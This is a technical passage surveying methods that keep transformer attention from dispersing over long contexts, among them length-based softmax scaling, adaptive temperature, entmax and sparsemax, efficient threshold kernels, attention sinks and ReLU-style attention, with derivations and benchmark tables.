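When all tokens are equally similar, the layer switches abruptly from averaging all tokens to copying each one. Chen and colleagues therefore also let the similarities vary. Under a further assumption about how tokens are distributed, they prove that for an intermediate range of $\gamma$, each token attends mainly to a small group of similar tokens. In their simulations with random vectors, the transition was sharp in 512 dimensions and gradual in two.

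The identity matrices make strong scaling look worse than it would be in a retrieval head. In this model, a token's best match is always itself, so tokens exchange no information when attention is fully concentrated. In a trained head, the best match can be a distant token, and putting all the weight on it copies the content the model needs. The critical value also depends on the similarities between tokens, so no single constant suits every head.

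### Which power of log n

Chen and colleagues present their result as a justification for both Qwen's rule and YaRN's, although they list YaRN's multiplier as growing like $(\log n)^2$, which in their model would eventually exceed any critical value. That growth rate describes only the limit. YaRN's square expands to $1 + 0.2 \log r + 0.01 (\log r)^2$, and at a thirty-two-fold extension the linear term supplies 85% of the increase. The squared term overtakes it only when the context is about 485 million times its original length. At practical lengths, YaRN's multiplier therefore grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of the extension.

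Hayase and Karakida tested different exponents $\xi$ on Qwen-7B-Chat, using books and scientific papers. They multiplied the scores by $(\log n / \log n_{\text{train}})^{\xi}$, where the training length $n_{\text{train}}$ was 8,192 tokens. Qwen's own rule uses $\xi = 1$, but perplexity was lowest when $\xi$ was about 2.5 for contexts of 16,384 tokens and about 2 for 32,768. The following table converts these exponents into the multiplier for the last token.

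| Rule | 16,384 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's rule | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| YaRN's formula | 1.14 | 1.30 |
| Lowest perplexity | 1.20 | 1.33 |

Qwen's rule sharpened the scores too little. The results are weaker evidence about the correct exponent, because the formula fixes the multiplier at 1 for the training length, so only a larger exponent can sharpen the scores more at longer lengths. The best exponent also changed when the context doubled, so no single exponent was best at both lengths.

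Hayase and Karakida also repeated Nakanishi's first experiment with a 124-million-parameter model. Without a constant term, the learned values fitted $\log n$ raised to a power of only 0.4 to 0.5. That curve rises by about a quarter between 64 and 1,024 tokens, whereas $\log n$ itself rises by two thirds. Each head could still add its own constant to the shared curve, so the fitted power doesn't describe the multiplier any one head used.

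Stronger support for their theory comes from the attention scores. They estimated the critical power by counting how many tokens scored close to the maximum at different lengths. The estimates were 1.7 to 2.3 for Qwen and 0.5 to 0.7 for the small model, each on the same side of 1 as the power found by experiment. This suggests that developers could choose a multiplier by measuring a model's scores. *SharpDraft* (2026) takes a related approach for small models that draft text for a larger model to check, deriving a multiplier that keeps the combined weight of the top $k$ tokens constant. It also separates the effect of having more tokens from the effect of changes in their scores.

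### Setting the temperature from entropy

A multiplier based on length treats a row that is already sharp the same as one that has dispersed. Veličković and colleagues instead propose adaptive temperature, which computes ordinary softmax weights, uses their entropy $H$ to choose a temperature, and then recomputes the weights. It leaves rows with an entropy of 0.5 nats or less unchanged and never raises the temperature above 1.

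They fitted the rule on the max retrieval task, using only cases where the correct item did not have the highest score. (If it does, the best temperature is always zero.) For each case, they tried temperatures from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one that gave the correct item the most weight. A fourth-degree polynomial then summarised the results:

$$\frac{1}{\theta} \approx -1.791 + 4.917H - 2.3H^2 + 0.481H^3 - 0.037H^4$$

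The temperature is about 0.79 at an entropy of 1 nat and 0.42 at 4 nats. It rises back to 1 at about 6 nats, the entropy of some 400 equally weighted tokens, so the formula stops sharpening the most dispersed rows.

#### The max retrieval experiment

In the max retrieval task, a small feedforward network processes each item, a single attention head combines the results, and another small network predicts the class of the item with the highest priority. The query is a random number unrelated to the answer.

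Veličković and colleagues trained the network for 100,000 steps on sets of 5 to 16 items, with a penalty on large parameters. They then tested it on larger sets with and without adaptive temperature, leaving the parameters unchanged. The accuracies below are averages over ten training runs.

| Items | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
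| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 512 | 70.1% | 72.5% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 2,048 | 35.7% | 39.4% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The improvement is statistically significant at 64 items and above, but it never recovers more than about 9% of the accuracy lost relative to 16 items. At 16,384 items, both versions do little better than guessing. The fitted formula may be partly responsible, since attention over that many items can reach an entropy of 9.7 nats, far above the point where the correction stops.

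#### Algorithms written as text

The second test used CLRS-Text, a benchmark in which a language model carries out 30 algorithms, such as sorting a list or finding a path through a graph, on text inputs. Adding the correction to an already trained Gemma 2B did not work well. Numbers in the benchmark often span several tokens, so a correction designed to focus on one item can concentrate the weights too much.

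Veličković and colleagues therefore used adaptive temperature in every head during both fine-tuning and testing, so that the model could adjust its queries and keys. The resulting model outperformed an ordinary fine-tuned model on nearly all the algorithms. The exceptions included heapsort, bubble sort and Kruskal's algorithm, which finds the cheapest set of links connecting a network. These tasks have relatively long inputs, which Veličković and colleagues suggest may exceed the range used to fit the formula.

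High entropy also doesn't always mean that a head needs sharpening, because a head that should average many tokens has high entropy when it works correctly. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, describes an alternative called Selective Attention, in which a small network computes the temperature from the query, so the model can learn which queries need sharp attention.

### When the wrong token scores highest

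All these methods preserve the order of the scores, so a wrong token that outscores the relevant one before sharpening still does so afterwards, and its lead in weight grows. The relevant token can nevertheless gain weight at first. If $\beta = 1/\theta$ is the number that multiplies the scores, the logarithm of token $i$'s weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{d \log p_i}{d\beta} = z_i - \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j z_j$$

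Sharpening softmax increases a token's weight as long as the token's score is above the weighted average of all scores. Sharpening also raises that average, and once the average passes the relevant token's score, further sharpening reduces that token's weight.

Suppose the relevant token scores 9, a distractor scores 10, and 100,000 other tokens score 0. The table shows how their weights change with the multiplier.

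| Multiplier | Relevant token | Distractor | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 17% | 77% |
| 1.4 | 19% | 75% | 6% |
| 2 | 12% | 88% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | under 0.1% |

Moderate sharpening takes weight from the many weak tokens and triples the relevant token's weight, but most of the weight it takes goes to the distractor. No multiplier gives the relevant token more than about 19%. If a cut-off removed the 100,000 weak tokens and left the temperature at 1, the relevant token would have 27%. The distractor would still have 2.7 times the relevant token's weight, compared with about 4 times at the best multiplier.

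## Sparsemax and entmax: thresholds with weights that sum to one

Sharpened softmax still gives every token some weight. Sparsemax and entmax instead compute a threshold from each row of scores, give no weight to tokens at or below it, and divide a total weight of one among the tokens above it. Martins and Astudillo introduced sparsemax in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016). In *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), Peters, Niculae and Martins generalised it to entmax, a family that includes both softmax and sparsemax. In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019), Correia, Niculae and Martins used entmax in transformers and let each head learn how sparse its attention should be.

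### How the scores determine the threshold

Sparsemax subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

$$p_i = [s_i - \tau]_+, \qquad [x]_+ = \max(x, 0)$$

Raising $\tau$ lowers the sum of the weights, so only one value of $\tau$ makes them add up to one.

Suppose two tokens score 2.0 and 1.8, and any number of others score 0.5. If sparsemax gives nonzero weight to only the top two, then $(2.0 - \tau) + (1.8 - \tau) = 1$, which gives $\tau = 1.4$ and weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The other tokens score below 1.4, so they get zero weight, as assumed, however many there are. Softmax at temperature 1 gives the top two a combined 45% of the weight when there are ten low-scoring tokens and 0.8% when there are a thousand.

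One way to find which tokens survive is to sort the scores from highest to lowest and compute, for each $k$, the threshold that would apply if the top $k$ tokens survived. This threshold is the sum of their scores minus 1, divided by $k$. The support is the largest group whose lowest score is above the group's threshold. In the example, the thresholds for one, two and three tokens are 1.0, 1.4 and 1.1. The third score, 0.5, is below 1.1, so two tokens survive.

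Entmax adds a parameter $\alpha$, greater than 1, that controls how readily weights become zero:

$$p_i = \big[(\alpha - 1)(s_i - \tau)\big]_+^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

At $\alpha = 2$ this is sparsemax, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes softmax. Most of the transformer experiments use $\alpha = 1.5$, where each surviving weight is the square of half the token's distance above the threshold. (Papers usually write $(\alpha-1)s_i - \tau$, so their $\tau$ is $\alpha - 1$ times the threshold used here.)

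With $\alpha = 1.5$ in the same example, the top two scores alone would put the threshold at 0.489. This is just under 0.5, so every low-scoring token now gets a tiny positive weight. The table gives the combined weight of the top two tokens.

| Low-scoring tokens | Softmax | Entmax, α = 1.5 | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 99.97% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 98.5% | 100% |

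Adding low-scoring tokens raises the entmax threshold towards 0.5 but never past it. The top two tokens together therefore always get at least $0.75^2 + 0.65^2$, or 98.5%, of the attention weight, even though every token in the context has nonzero weight.

The zeros come from the way entmax balances concentration against spread. Its weights are the ones that maximise

$$\sum_i p_i s_i + \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)} \sum_i \left(p_i - p_i^{\alpha}\right)$$

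The first sum is largest when all the weight is on the highest score. The second is the Tsallis entropy, which generalises Shannon entropy and is largest when the weights are equal. Softmax maximises the same expression with Shannon entropy in place of the second sum. Shannon entropy has an infinite slope where a weight is zero, so giving a token a little weight always increases the total, however low its score. Tsallis entropy has a finite slope there, so a token with a low enough score gets zero weight. For $\alpha = 2$, the solution is the set of weights closest to the scores in Euclidean distance.

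### Weights that stay the same as the context grows

Vasylenko and colleagues prove that adding a token whose score is at or below the threshold leaves every existing entmax weight unchanged. The new token gets zero weight, so the weights still sum to one with the same threshold. Under softmax, any new token reduces the weight of every other token.

A new token that scores above the threshold does take weight from the existing tokens. If a token with a score of 1.5 joins the sparsemax example, the threshold rises from 1.4 to 1.433 and the weights become 0.567, 0.367 and 0.067. A token with a high enough score takes all the weight. The lemma therefore protects a row only from added tokens that score no higher than the threshold.

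For the case where $k$ relevant tokens share the top score and all others score $\Delta$ lower, Vasylenko and colleagues work out the margin that removes the others completely. If the top $k$ tokens survive alone, each has a weight of $1/k$. Putting that weight into the entmax formula gives the distance from the top score down to the threshold, and the other tokens get zero if they are at least that far below:

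$$\Delta \ge \frac{k^{-(\alpha-1)}}{\alpha - 1}$$

The context length does not appear in this condition. The table shows the margin for several values of $\alpha$.

| Relevant tokens | α = 1.25 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 (sparsemax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Softmax at temperature 1 needs a margin of 16 to put 90% of the weight on one token among a million. The margin it needs keeps growing with the context, whereas entmax's stays at 2. This growth matters more than the difference between 16 and 2 at a single length, because a model can learn larger scores for softmax.

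#### When the margin is too small

Below this margin, all the lower-scoring tokens enter the support at once. The top token still doesn't lose its weight as the context grows, however. If any other token survives, the threshold must lie below that token's score, so a token that outscores every other by $\Delta$ has a weight of at least

$$\big[(\alpha-1)\Delta\big]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

until this reaches 1. With $\alpha = 1.5$, a lead of 1 guarantees 25% of the weight and a lead of 1.5 guarantees 56%, whatever the number of rivals and however their scores vary. With sparsemax, a lead of 0.5 guarantees half.

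Vasylenko and colleagues use this behavior in a counterexample to representational collapse, in which softmax makes two different long inputs produce nearly the same output vector. In their example, the last token scores 0.5 and all earlier tokens score 0. Sparsemax gives the last token about half the weight, and the earlier tokens share the rest. If the last token is repeated, the two copies get half each and the earlier tokens get nothing. The outputs with and without the repeated token therefore differ by about the same amount at any length. With softmax, both outputs approach the average of the earlier tokens as the input grows, so the difference between them shrinks toward zero.

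### Near-ties and growing supports

If $m$ tokens get nonzero weight, the entropy can't exceed $\log m$. Vasylenko and colleagues conclude that when the support grows no faster than $n^c$, for some $c$ below 1, normalised entropy stays at or below $c$ in the limit. This is why entmax counts as concentration-resilient. But the definition of entmax doesn't ensure that the support grows this slowly. Its growth depends on how many tokens score close to the maximum.

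Suppose that scores keep alternating between 1 and 0 as the context grows. Entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$ or 2 soon gives zero weight to every token that scores 0 and equal weight to every token that scores 1. Half of the tokens still have nonzero weight, so normalised entropy tends to 1, as it does with softmax.

If scores are spread evenly over a fixed range, adding tokens shrinks the gaps between the highest scores, so more tokens score close to the maximum. The entmax support then grows like $n^{1/\alpha}$, and normalised entropy tends to $1/\alpha$, which is 0.67 for $\alpha = 1.5$ and 0.5 for sparsemax. The row counts as concentrated under the formal definition, but its largest weight still goes to zero.

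The table gives the approximate number of tokens with nonzero weight in four cases. The uniform scores have a range of 1, and the normal scores have a standard deviation of 1.

| Scores | α = 1.5, n = 1,000 | α = 1.5, n = 1,000,000 | Sparsemax, n = 1,000 | Sparsemax, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token 2 points above the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half at 1, half at 0 | 500 | 500,000 | 500 | 500,000 |
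| Uniform | 230 | 22,900 | 45 | 1,400 |
| Normal | 20 | 43 | 4 | 6 |

Entmax works well when scores are normally distributed, because few of them are near the maximum. If a relevant token scores 6 and a million other tokens have standard normal scores, entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$ gives the relevant token about three quarters of the weight on average and divides the rest among only around ten others. Softmax gives the relevant token 0.02%.

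Entmax can remove low-scoring tokens without helping against a distractor that scores higher than the relevant token. Because no weight can exceed 1, the threshold is never more than $1/(\alpha-1)$ below the highest score, which is 1 point for sparsemax and 2 points for $\alpha = 1.5$. Any token at least that far below the highest score gets zero weight. Suppose the relevant token scores 9, a distractor scores 10 and 100,000 others score 0. Entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$ gives 17% of the weight to the relevant token and 83% to the distractor, while sparsemax gives all of it to the distractor. Softmax at its best temperature gave the relevant token about 19%, slightly more than entmax does.

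Trained models do give many tokens exactly zero weight. *AdaSplash* (Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins, 2025) reports high sparsity in every layer except the first of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model with $\alpha = 1.5$, on an input of 1,024 tokens. This result covers only one fairly short length, so it doesn't show how fast the support grows.

### Too few survivors

Some heads need to combine information from much of the text, and a threshold can remove too much of it. Vasylenko and colleagues argue that entmax at a fixed temperature becomes too concentrated in long texts, because the range of $n$ normally distributed scores grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$.

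If scores are normally distributed and $\alpha = 1.5$, the number of tokens with nonzero weight rises from about 20 to 43 as the context grows from a thousand tokens to a million, but their share of the context falls from 2% to 0.004%. This is enough for a head that needs a fixed number of tokens if it was enough at the shorter length, but a head that has to average over, say, a tenth of the document gets only a tiny, arbitrary sample of it.

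#### Adaptive scaling

Their remedy, Adaptive-Scalable Entmax (ASEntmax), multiplies the scores by a number that depends on the length and the query before applying entmax:

$$\text{ASEntmax}(s) = \alpha\text{-entmax}\Big(\big(\delta + \beta(\log n)^{\gamma}\big)\,s\Big)$$

Here $\delta$ is a constant for each head, not the score spread. Each head computes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the querying token's vector, using two learned vectors of its own. One function keeps $\beta$ positive, and another keeps $\gamma$ between fixed negative and positive limits. When $\gamma$ is positive, the multiplier grows with the context, which spreads the scores apart and leaves fewer tokens with nonzero weight. When $\gamma$ is negative, the multiplier shrinks as the context grows, which brings the scores closer together and gives more tokens nonzero weight. Setting $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary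 entmax.

With $\delta = 0$ and $\gamma = -0.5$, the multiplier falls at the same rate as the range of normal scores grows, so the range of the scaled scores stays constant. The share of survivors still falls as the context grows. If the multiplier is 1 at a thousand tokens, it falls to 0.71 at a million, where about 80 tokens survive instead of the 43 that would survive if it stayed at 1. To keep the share at 2%, the multiplier would have to fall to about 1/32, because for $\alpha = 1.5$ it must shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$. No power of $\log n$ falls that fast indefinitely, although a strongly negative $\gamma$ can come close over a limited range of lengths.

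In their synthetic tests, Vasylenko and colleagues set $\delta$ to 1. Because $\beta$ is positive, the multiplier stays above 1, and a negative $\gamma$ can only lower it towards 1 as the text grows. The model can still learn smaller queries and keys to offset a large multiplier at the training length. The scaled scores then move closer together on longer texts as the multiplier falls.

The learned values of $\gamma$ suited the tasks. On sequence copying, every head learned a negative $\gamma$, and ASEntmax kept working at lengths where ordinary entmax failed. On max retrieval, where one item matters, $\gamma = 3$ worked best of the four positive values tested.

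Evidence for this formula in language models is weaker. Vasylenko and colleagues trained a model with about 120 million parameters in which each head learned a separate multiplier for each of 1,024 positions, then fitted curves to the results. Heads differed widely. The curve with a free power of $\log n$ had an $R^2$ of 0.17, so it explained 17% of the variation, compared with 0.12 for a straight line. A plain logarithm had an $R^2$ of −14, so it fitted far worse than a constant. A least-squares fit with a free constant term can't do that, so the comparison probably restricted the logarithmic curve in some way. The experiment supports separate scaling for each head more clearly than this curve.

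### How a threshold turns ALiBi into a window

ALiBi's distance penalty makes a distant token's weight very small under softmax, but never zero. With entmax, the same penalty pushes every token beyond some distance below the threshold, so those tokens get zero weight.

The maximum distance follows from the limits on the scores. Suppose that all scores lie between $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ before the penalty. The query's own token has no penalty, so the highest score in the row is at least $s_{\min}$, and the threshold is at least $s_{\min} - 1/(\alpha-1)$. A token $d$ places back scores at most $s_{\max} - md$, where $m$ is the head's slope. It therefore gets zero weight whenever

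$$d \ge \frac{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \frac{1}{\alpha-1}}{m}$$

Vasylenko and colleagues prove nearly the same bound, but one token longer. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and Gemma 2B's average spread of 5.69, a head with a slope of 1/2 can attend at most 15 tokens back, and a head with a slope of 1/256 at most about 1,970. The actual window is usually narrower and varies with the text, because a strong match nearby raises the threshold.

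These windows do not widen as the text grows, so the ALiBi heads cover the same local range at any length but cannot retrieve anything from farther away. In Vasylenko and colleagues' models, the NoPE heads handle distant retrieval, where whether a token passes the threshold depends only on content.

RoPE produces less regular patterns because its contribution to the score rises and falls with distance. A token can pass the threshold at one distance, fail at a greater one and pass again further back. At positions beyond the training range, these gaps could give a relevant token zero weight, whereas softmax would only reduce its weight.

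### Gradients for surviving and pruned tokens

Training adjusts scores according to how small changes in them affect the output. A small change to a score below the threshold has no effect, so a pruned token's score receives no gradient from that head. For the survivors, the effect of score $j$ on weight $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_j} = u_i \mathbf{1}_{i=j} - \frac{u_i u_j}{\sum_k u_k}, \qquad u_i = p_i^{2-\alpha}$$

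with $u_i = 0$ for pruned tokens. In the sparsemax example, raising the top score from 2.0 to 2.1 changes the weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.65 and 0.35. Raising one of the low scores from 0.5 to 1.4 changes nothing.

This is a risk early in training, when a head may prune a relevant token before it has learned to give it a high score. The head can still recover, because lowering the scores of the tokens it kept also lowers the threshold, and the same query and key matrices receive gradients from other texts in which the relevant token is kept. Softmax has a milder version of the problem, because the gradient for a token's score is proportional to the token's weight and so is tiny when that weight is near zero. When Gonçalves and colleagues converted models already trained with softmax, they raised $\alpha$ gradually from 1 to 1.5 or 2 over the first billion training tokens to make the transition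 smoother.

If only one token survives, the formula gives zero for every pair of tokens, and the head's scores get no gradient. This happens when one token's score exceeds every other score by only $1/(\alpha-1)$, which is 0.067 at $\alpha = 16$ and 0.016 at $\alpha = 64$. Vasylenko and colleagues found that increasing $\alpha$ improved max retrieval up to 16 but hurt it at 32 and 64, and they attribute the decline to this loss of gradient.

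Entmax weights change continuously as a token crosses the threshold, because the token enters with a weight of zero. *AdaSplash-2* (Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gradients are also continuous when $\alpha$ is below 2. At $\alpha = 2$ they jump whenever a token enters or leaves the support.

Zero weights can also make the remaining gradients larger. In a network with $L$ layers, the number of paths a gradient can take from the output to an early token grows like $n^L$ with softmax, and most of those paths carry very little gradient. If each query keeps only $m$ tokens, the number grows like $m^L$. Vasylenko and colleagues trained eight-layer networks to copy tokens across sequences of 256. Gradients were up to six times larger with entmax than with softmax, and on average fewer than five tokens had nonzero weight in the first layer. Larger gradients help only if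 the remaining paths include those to the relevant tokens.

### The cost of finding the threshold

Entmax is harder to compute efficiently than softmax. FlashAttention-2, a widely used GPU program for softmax attention, processes the keys in blocks and keeps a running total for the denominator, so it needs only one pass over the keys and never stores the full table of scores. Entmax can't use a running total in the same way, because the threshold determines which tokens count towards the sum.

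Sorting gives the exact threshold for $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 2$, but it is slow on GPUs and needs all the scores in memory. Bisection works for any $\alpha$. It starts from two limits on the threshold:

$$s_{\max} - \frac{1}{\alpha-1} \;\le\; \tau \;\le\; s_{\max} - \frac{n^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha-1}$$

The largest weight is at most 1, which gives the lower limit, and at least $1/n$, which gives the upper limit. Bisection tries the midpoint as the threshold and adds up the weights. The threshold must be higher if the total is above 1 and lower if it is below 1. Each step halves the interval but requires another pass over the scores.

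AdaSplash finds the threshold in fewer steps by using Halley's method, which estimates it from the slope and curvature of the sum. If an estimate lands outside the limits, AdaSplash falls back on bisection. With $\alpha = 1.5$, it reached machine precision in 3 steps, compared with 23 for bisection alone. It also divides the table of weights into blocks and skips those that contain only zeros when computing the output and gradients. Gonçalves and colleagues compared the computing resources needed to train GPT-2 on contexts of 1,024 tokens.

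| Method | Seconds per training step | Peak memory per GPU (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with FlashAttention-2 | 0.98 | 52.5 |
| Entmax with AdaSplash | 1.03 | 52.5 |
| Entmax with sorting | 3.61 | 73.8 |
| Entmax with bisection | 7.78 | 77.6 |

AdaSplash-2, released in April 2026, starts from a better estimate of the threshold. It counts how many scores fall into each of eight equal intervals between the lowest possible threshold and the top score, then solves for the threshold as if every score were at the bottom of its interval. The estimate is never too high, so it cannot remove a token that should be kept, and it is too low by at most one interval. One or two further steps are usually enough.

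In tests on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU, Gonçalves and colleagues found that AdaSplash-2 matched or beat FlashAttention-2 in training speed once more than about 60% of the blocks were empty, meaning that all their weights were zero. At very high sparsity it was more than twice as fast. A block covers 64 queries and 64 keys, and AdaSplash-2 has to process it if even one of its 4,096 weights is nonzero. The same number of zeros therefore saves much less time when the nonzero weights are scattered than when they are clustered. Finding the threshold still makes the forward computation slower than softmax in many cases, and most of the gain comes from the gradient computation. The comparison does not include FlashAttention-3, which uses features of newer GPUs.

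#### Generating text

Neither program removes the main bottleneck in generating text. For each new token, the model reads the stored keys and values of the whole context from memory, and entmax has to examine every key to determine which weights are zero. *EntmaxKV* (Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso, 2026) avoids most of this reading by dividing the stored tokens into pages and keeping a short summary of each page's keys, such as the smallest and largest value in each coordinate. The summary gives an upper limit on the score of any token in the page, so the program can choose promising pages without loading them first.

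If the chosen pages contain every token in the support, the result is exactly the same as with the whole context. With softmax, skipping any token introduces some error. In both cases, if the skipped tokens would have had a total weight of $w$ and no value vector is longer than $B$, removing them and rescaling the remaining weights changes the output by at most $2Bw$.

One version reads a fixed number of pages. Another treats the scores within each page as normally distributed, estimates the threshold from the page averages and variances, and reads the pages likely to contain a token above it, so the number of pages varies with the query. Either version can miss part of the support, because a fixed budget may be too small and the scores in a page may not follow a normal distribution. Duarte and colleagues report generation up to 2.88 times as fast as full softmax attention and 5.5 times as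 fast as full entmax attention, in tests of up to a million tokens. They tested accuracy on models with a billion parameters at a context length of 32,000 tokens.

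## ReLU attention with a fixed threshold

Entmax removes weak tokens, but its weights add up to one even when nothing in the context is relevant. Rectified attention drops that constraint by applying ReLU, the function $\max(x, 0)$, to each score separately. Only tokens that score above a fixed threshold of zero get any weight, so a head can give every token zero weight. However, the number of irrelevant tokens that pass a fixed threshold grows in proportion to the context length, so the weights still disperse.

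### Attention sinks

Many attention heads are useful only at certain points in a text, but their softmax weights must add up to one at every point. In most trained transformers, much of the unneeded attention goes to the first token, which is usually a marker with no meaning of its own. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in a 15-billion-parameter model, where the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer.

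*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax needs a sink for one simple task. When a trigger token appears, the head must output the average of the tokens so far, and at every other position it must output zero. If the head puts weight on ordinary tokens at non-trigger positions, their value vectors must be close to zero, but then it can't output their average when the trigger appears. The first token has no content to average, so its value can be zero, and nearly all the weight at non-trigger positions has to go there. With several layers, the proof guarantees a sink in at least one of them.

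Some heads in real models work similarly. Ran-Milo points to one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code but not on Wikipedia text.

ReLU attention solves the same task with no weight on the first token, both in a proof and in small trained models. The proof that a sink is necessary applies to any attention whose weights always sum to at least some positive constant, provided that adding a token never raises another token's weight. Entmax meets both conditions, so it also needs a sink, even though it can set weights to exactly zero.

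The training objective also affects the sink. Rizwan and colleagues removed almost all of it from a model with about a million parameters by changing only the objective.

Long contexts weaken a sink just as they weaken a relevant token. If 1,000 other tokens all have the same score, a sink needs a score 11.5 higher to hold 99% of the softmax weight. With a million such tokens, the same margin leaves it with 9%, and the head outputs roughly an average of the text when it should output nothing. A learned gate on the head's output can prevent this by shrinking the output towards zero. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison, gating cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. When the gate is open, however, the softmax weights still disperse as the context grows.

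### ReLA

Zhang, Titov and Sennrich (2021), in *Sparse Attention with Linear Units*, replaced softmax with ReLU in translation models. Their method, rectified linear attention (ReLA), computes

$$a_j = \max(s_j, 0), \qquad \text{output} = \text{RMSNorm}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j v_j\Big)$$

RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its components and then multiplies each component by a learned number. Softmax weights sum to one, which limits the size of the output. ReLU weights have no fixed total, so RMSNorm controls the output's size instead. The model failed to train with ReLU alone. Adding RMSNorm allowed it to train, but its English-to-German translations scored 0.9 points lower than the softmax model's on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. A learned gate that shrinks the output narrowed the gap to 0.3 points.

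Some ReLA heads learned to give no weight to any token for most queries. One was inactive for 95% of queries but almost always active after a comma. Heads linking the two languages were inactive more often when the translation didn't match the source. Zhang and colleagues ranked the training data by this inactivity and checked 100 sentence pairs from each end. About 95% of the pairs with the least inactivity were correct translations, compared with about 1% of those with the most.

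Although the threshold is always zero, the model can learn to make most scores negative, which has the same effect as raising it.

### Other replacements for the fixed total

In *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers*, Wortsman, Lee and colleagues (2023) divide by the number of tokens instead, giving each token a weight of $\max(s_j, 0)/n$. Softmax weights average exactly $1/n$, and this division keeps ReLU weights near that level at the start of training. Accuracy on images approached or matched softmax's across a range of model sizes. Dividing by smaller powers of $n$ usually worked less well, though Wortsman and colleagues could not explain why.

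Dividing by $n$ suits heads that compute averages. Without it, repeating a text would double the output of ReLU attention, while the average would stay the same. But the division is a drawback for retrieval, because a relevant token's weight falls in proportion to $1/n$ even when no other token passes the threshold.

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, keep a denominator but let the weights add up to less than one:

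$$p_j = \frac{\max(e^{s_j} - 1,\, 0)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} |e^{s_k} - 1|}$$

In Softpick, tokens with negative scores get no weight but still add to the denominator, which also gives their scores a gradient. In Softpick models with 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters, no head gave the first token more than 20% of its attention on average, whereas 68% and 42% of heads did with softmax. Over 95% of Softpick's weights were exactly zero in both models. In shorter training runs, Zuhri and colleagues also tested a version that left negative scores out of the denominator, so that the remaining weights added up to one. In that version, 61% of the weights were zero, but a third of the heads still gave the first token more than 20% of their attention on average, compared with 48% for softmax.

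Softpick matched softmax in the smaller model but did worse on every benchmark in the larger one. This may be because some attention heads become mostly inactive. By the end of training, 21% of heads in the larger model and 9% in the smaller one produced almost no output for at least 95% of tokens. Removing these heads barely affected the larger model but raised the smaller one's perplexity from 26 to 65, so some of them were important for the few tokens where they were active.

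The other suspected reason is what Zuhri and colleagues call underscoring. Each strongly negative score adds almost 1 to the denominator, so irrelevant tokens reduce a relevant token's weight even though their own weight is zero. Softpick scored close to softmax on a test of retrieving a hidden number, with 75% against 73% at about 3,000 tokens and 66.5% against 70.5% at about 4,200.

Sigmoid attention also computes each weight separately but never gives an exact zero. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, subtract $\log n$ from each score to replace the missing normalisation, which gives a weight of

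$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j} + n}$$

A token therefore needs a score of $\log n$ to get a weight of one half. In a 1-billion-parameter model, sigmoid attention matched softmax on contexts of 2,048 tokens. At 4,096 tokens it fell a point behind on average, until Ramapuram and colleagues also normalised the attention output. With that addition, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.6% on standard benchmarks, compared with 59.0% for softmax.

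The table compares the methods when one token scores 5 and all the others score −1. It shows weights before any normalisation of the output, and the share is the token's weight divided by the sum of all weights.

| Method | Weight, n = 1,000 | Weight, n = 1,000,000 | Share, n = 1,000 | Share, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.29 | 0.0004 | 29% | 0.04% |
| Sigmoid with −log n | 0.13 | 0.00015 | 26% | 0.04% |
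| Softpick | 0.19 | 0.0002 | 100% | 100% |
| ReLU divided by n | 0.005 | 0.000005 | 100% | 100% |
| ReLA | 5 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

All three rectified methods put all their attention weight on the relevant token, but with Softpick and division by $n$, the head's output shrinks as the context grows. Normalizing the output would restore its size. The example favors all three methods because no irrelevant token scores above zero.

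### Why a fixed threshold still disperses

In real text, some unrelated tokens pass the threshold by chance. If each does so with probability $p$, about $pn$ of them pass. Training can lower $p$, but with a fixed threshold nothing makes $p$ fall as the context grows.

Rectified weights need not add up to one, so Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling*, divide them by their total before computing entropy. For weights $a_j$, this gives

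$$H = \log \sum_{j} a_j - \frac{\sum_{j} a_j \log a_j}{\sum_{j} a_j}$$

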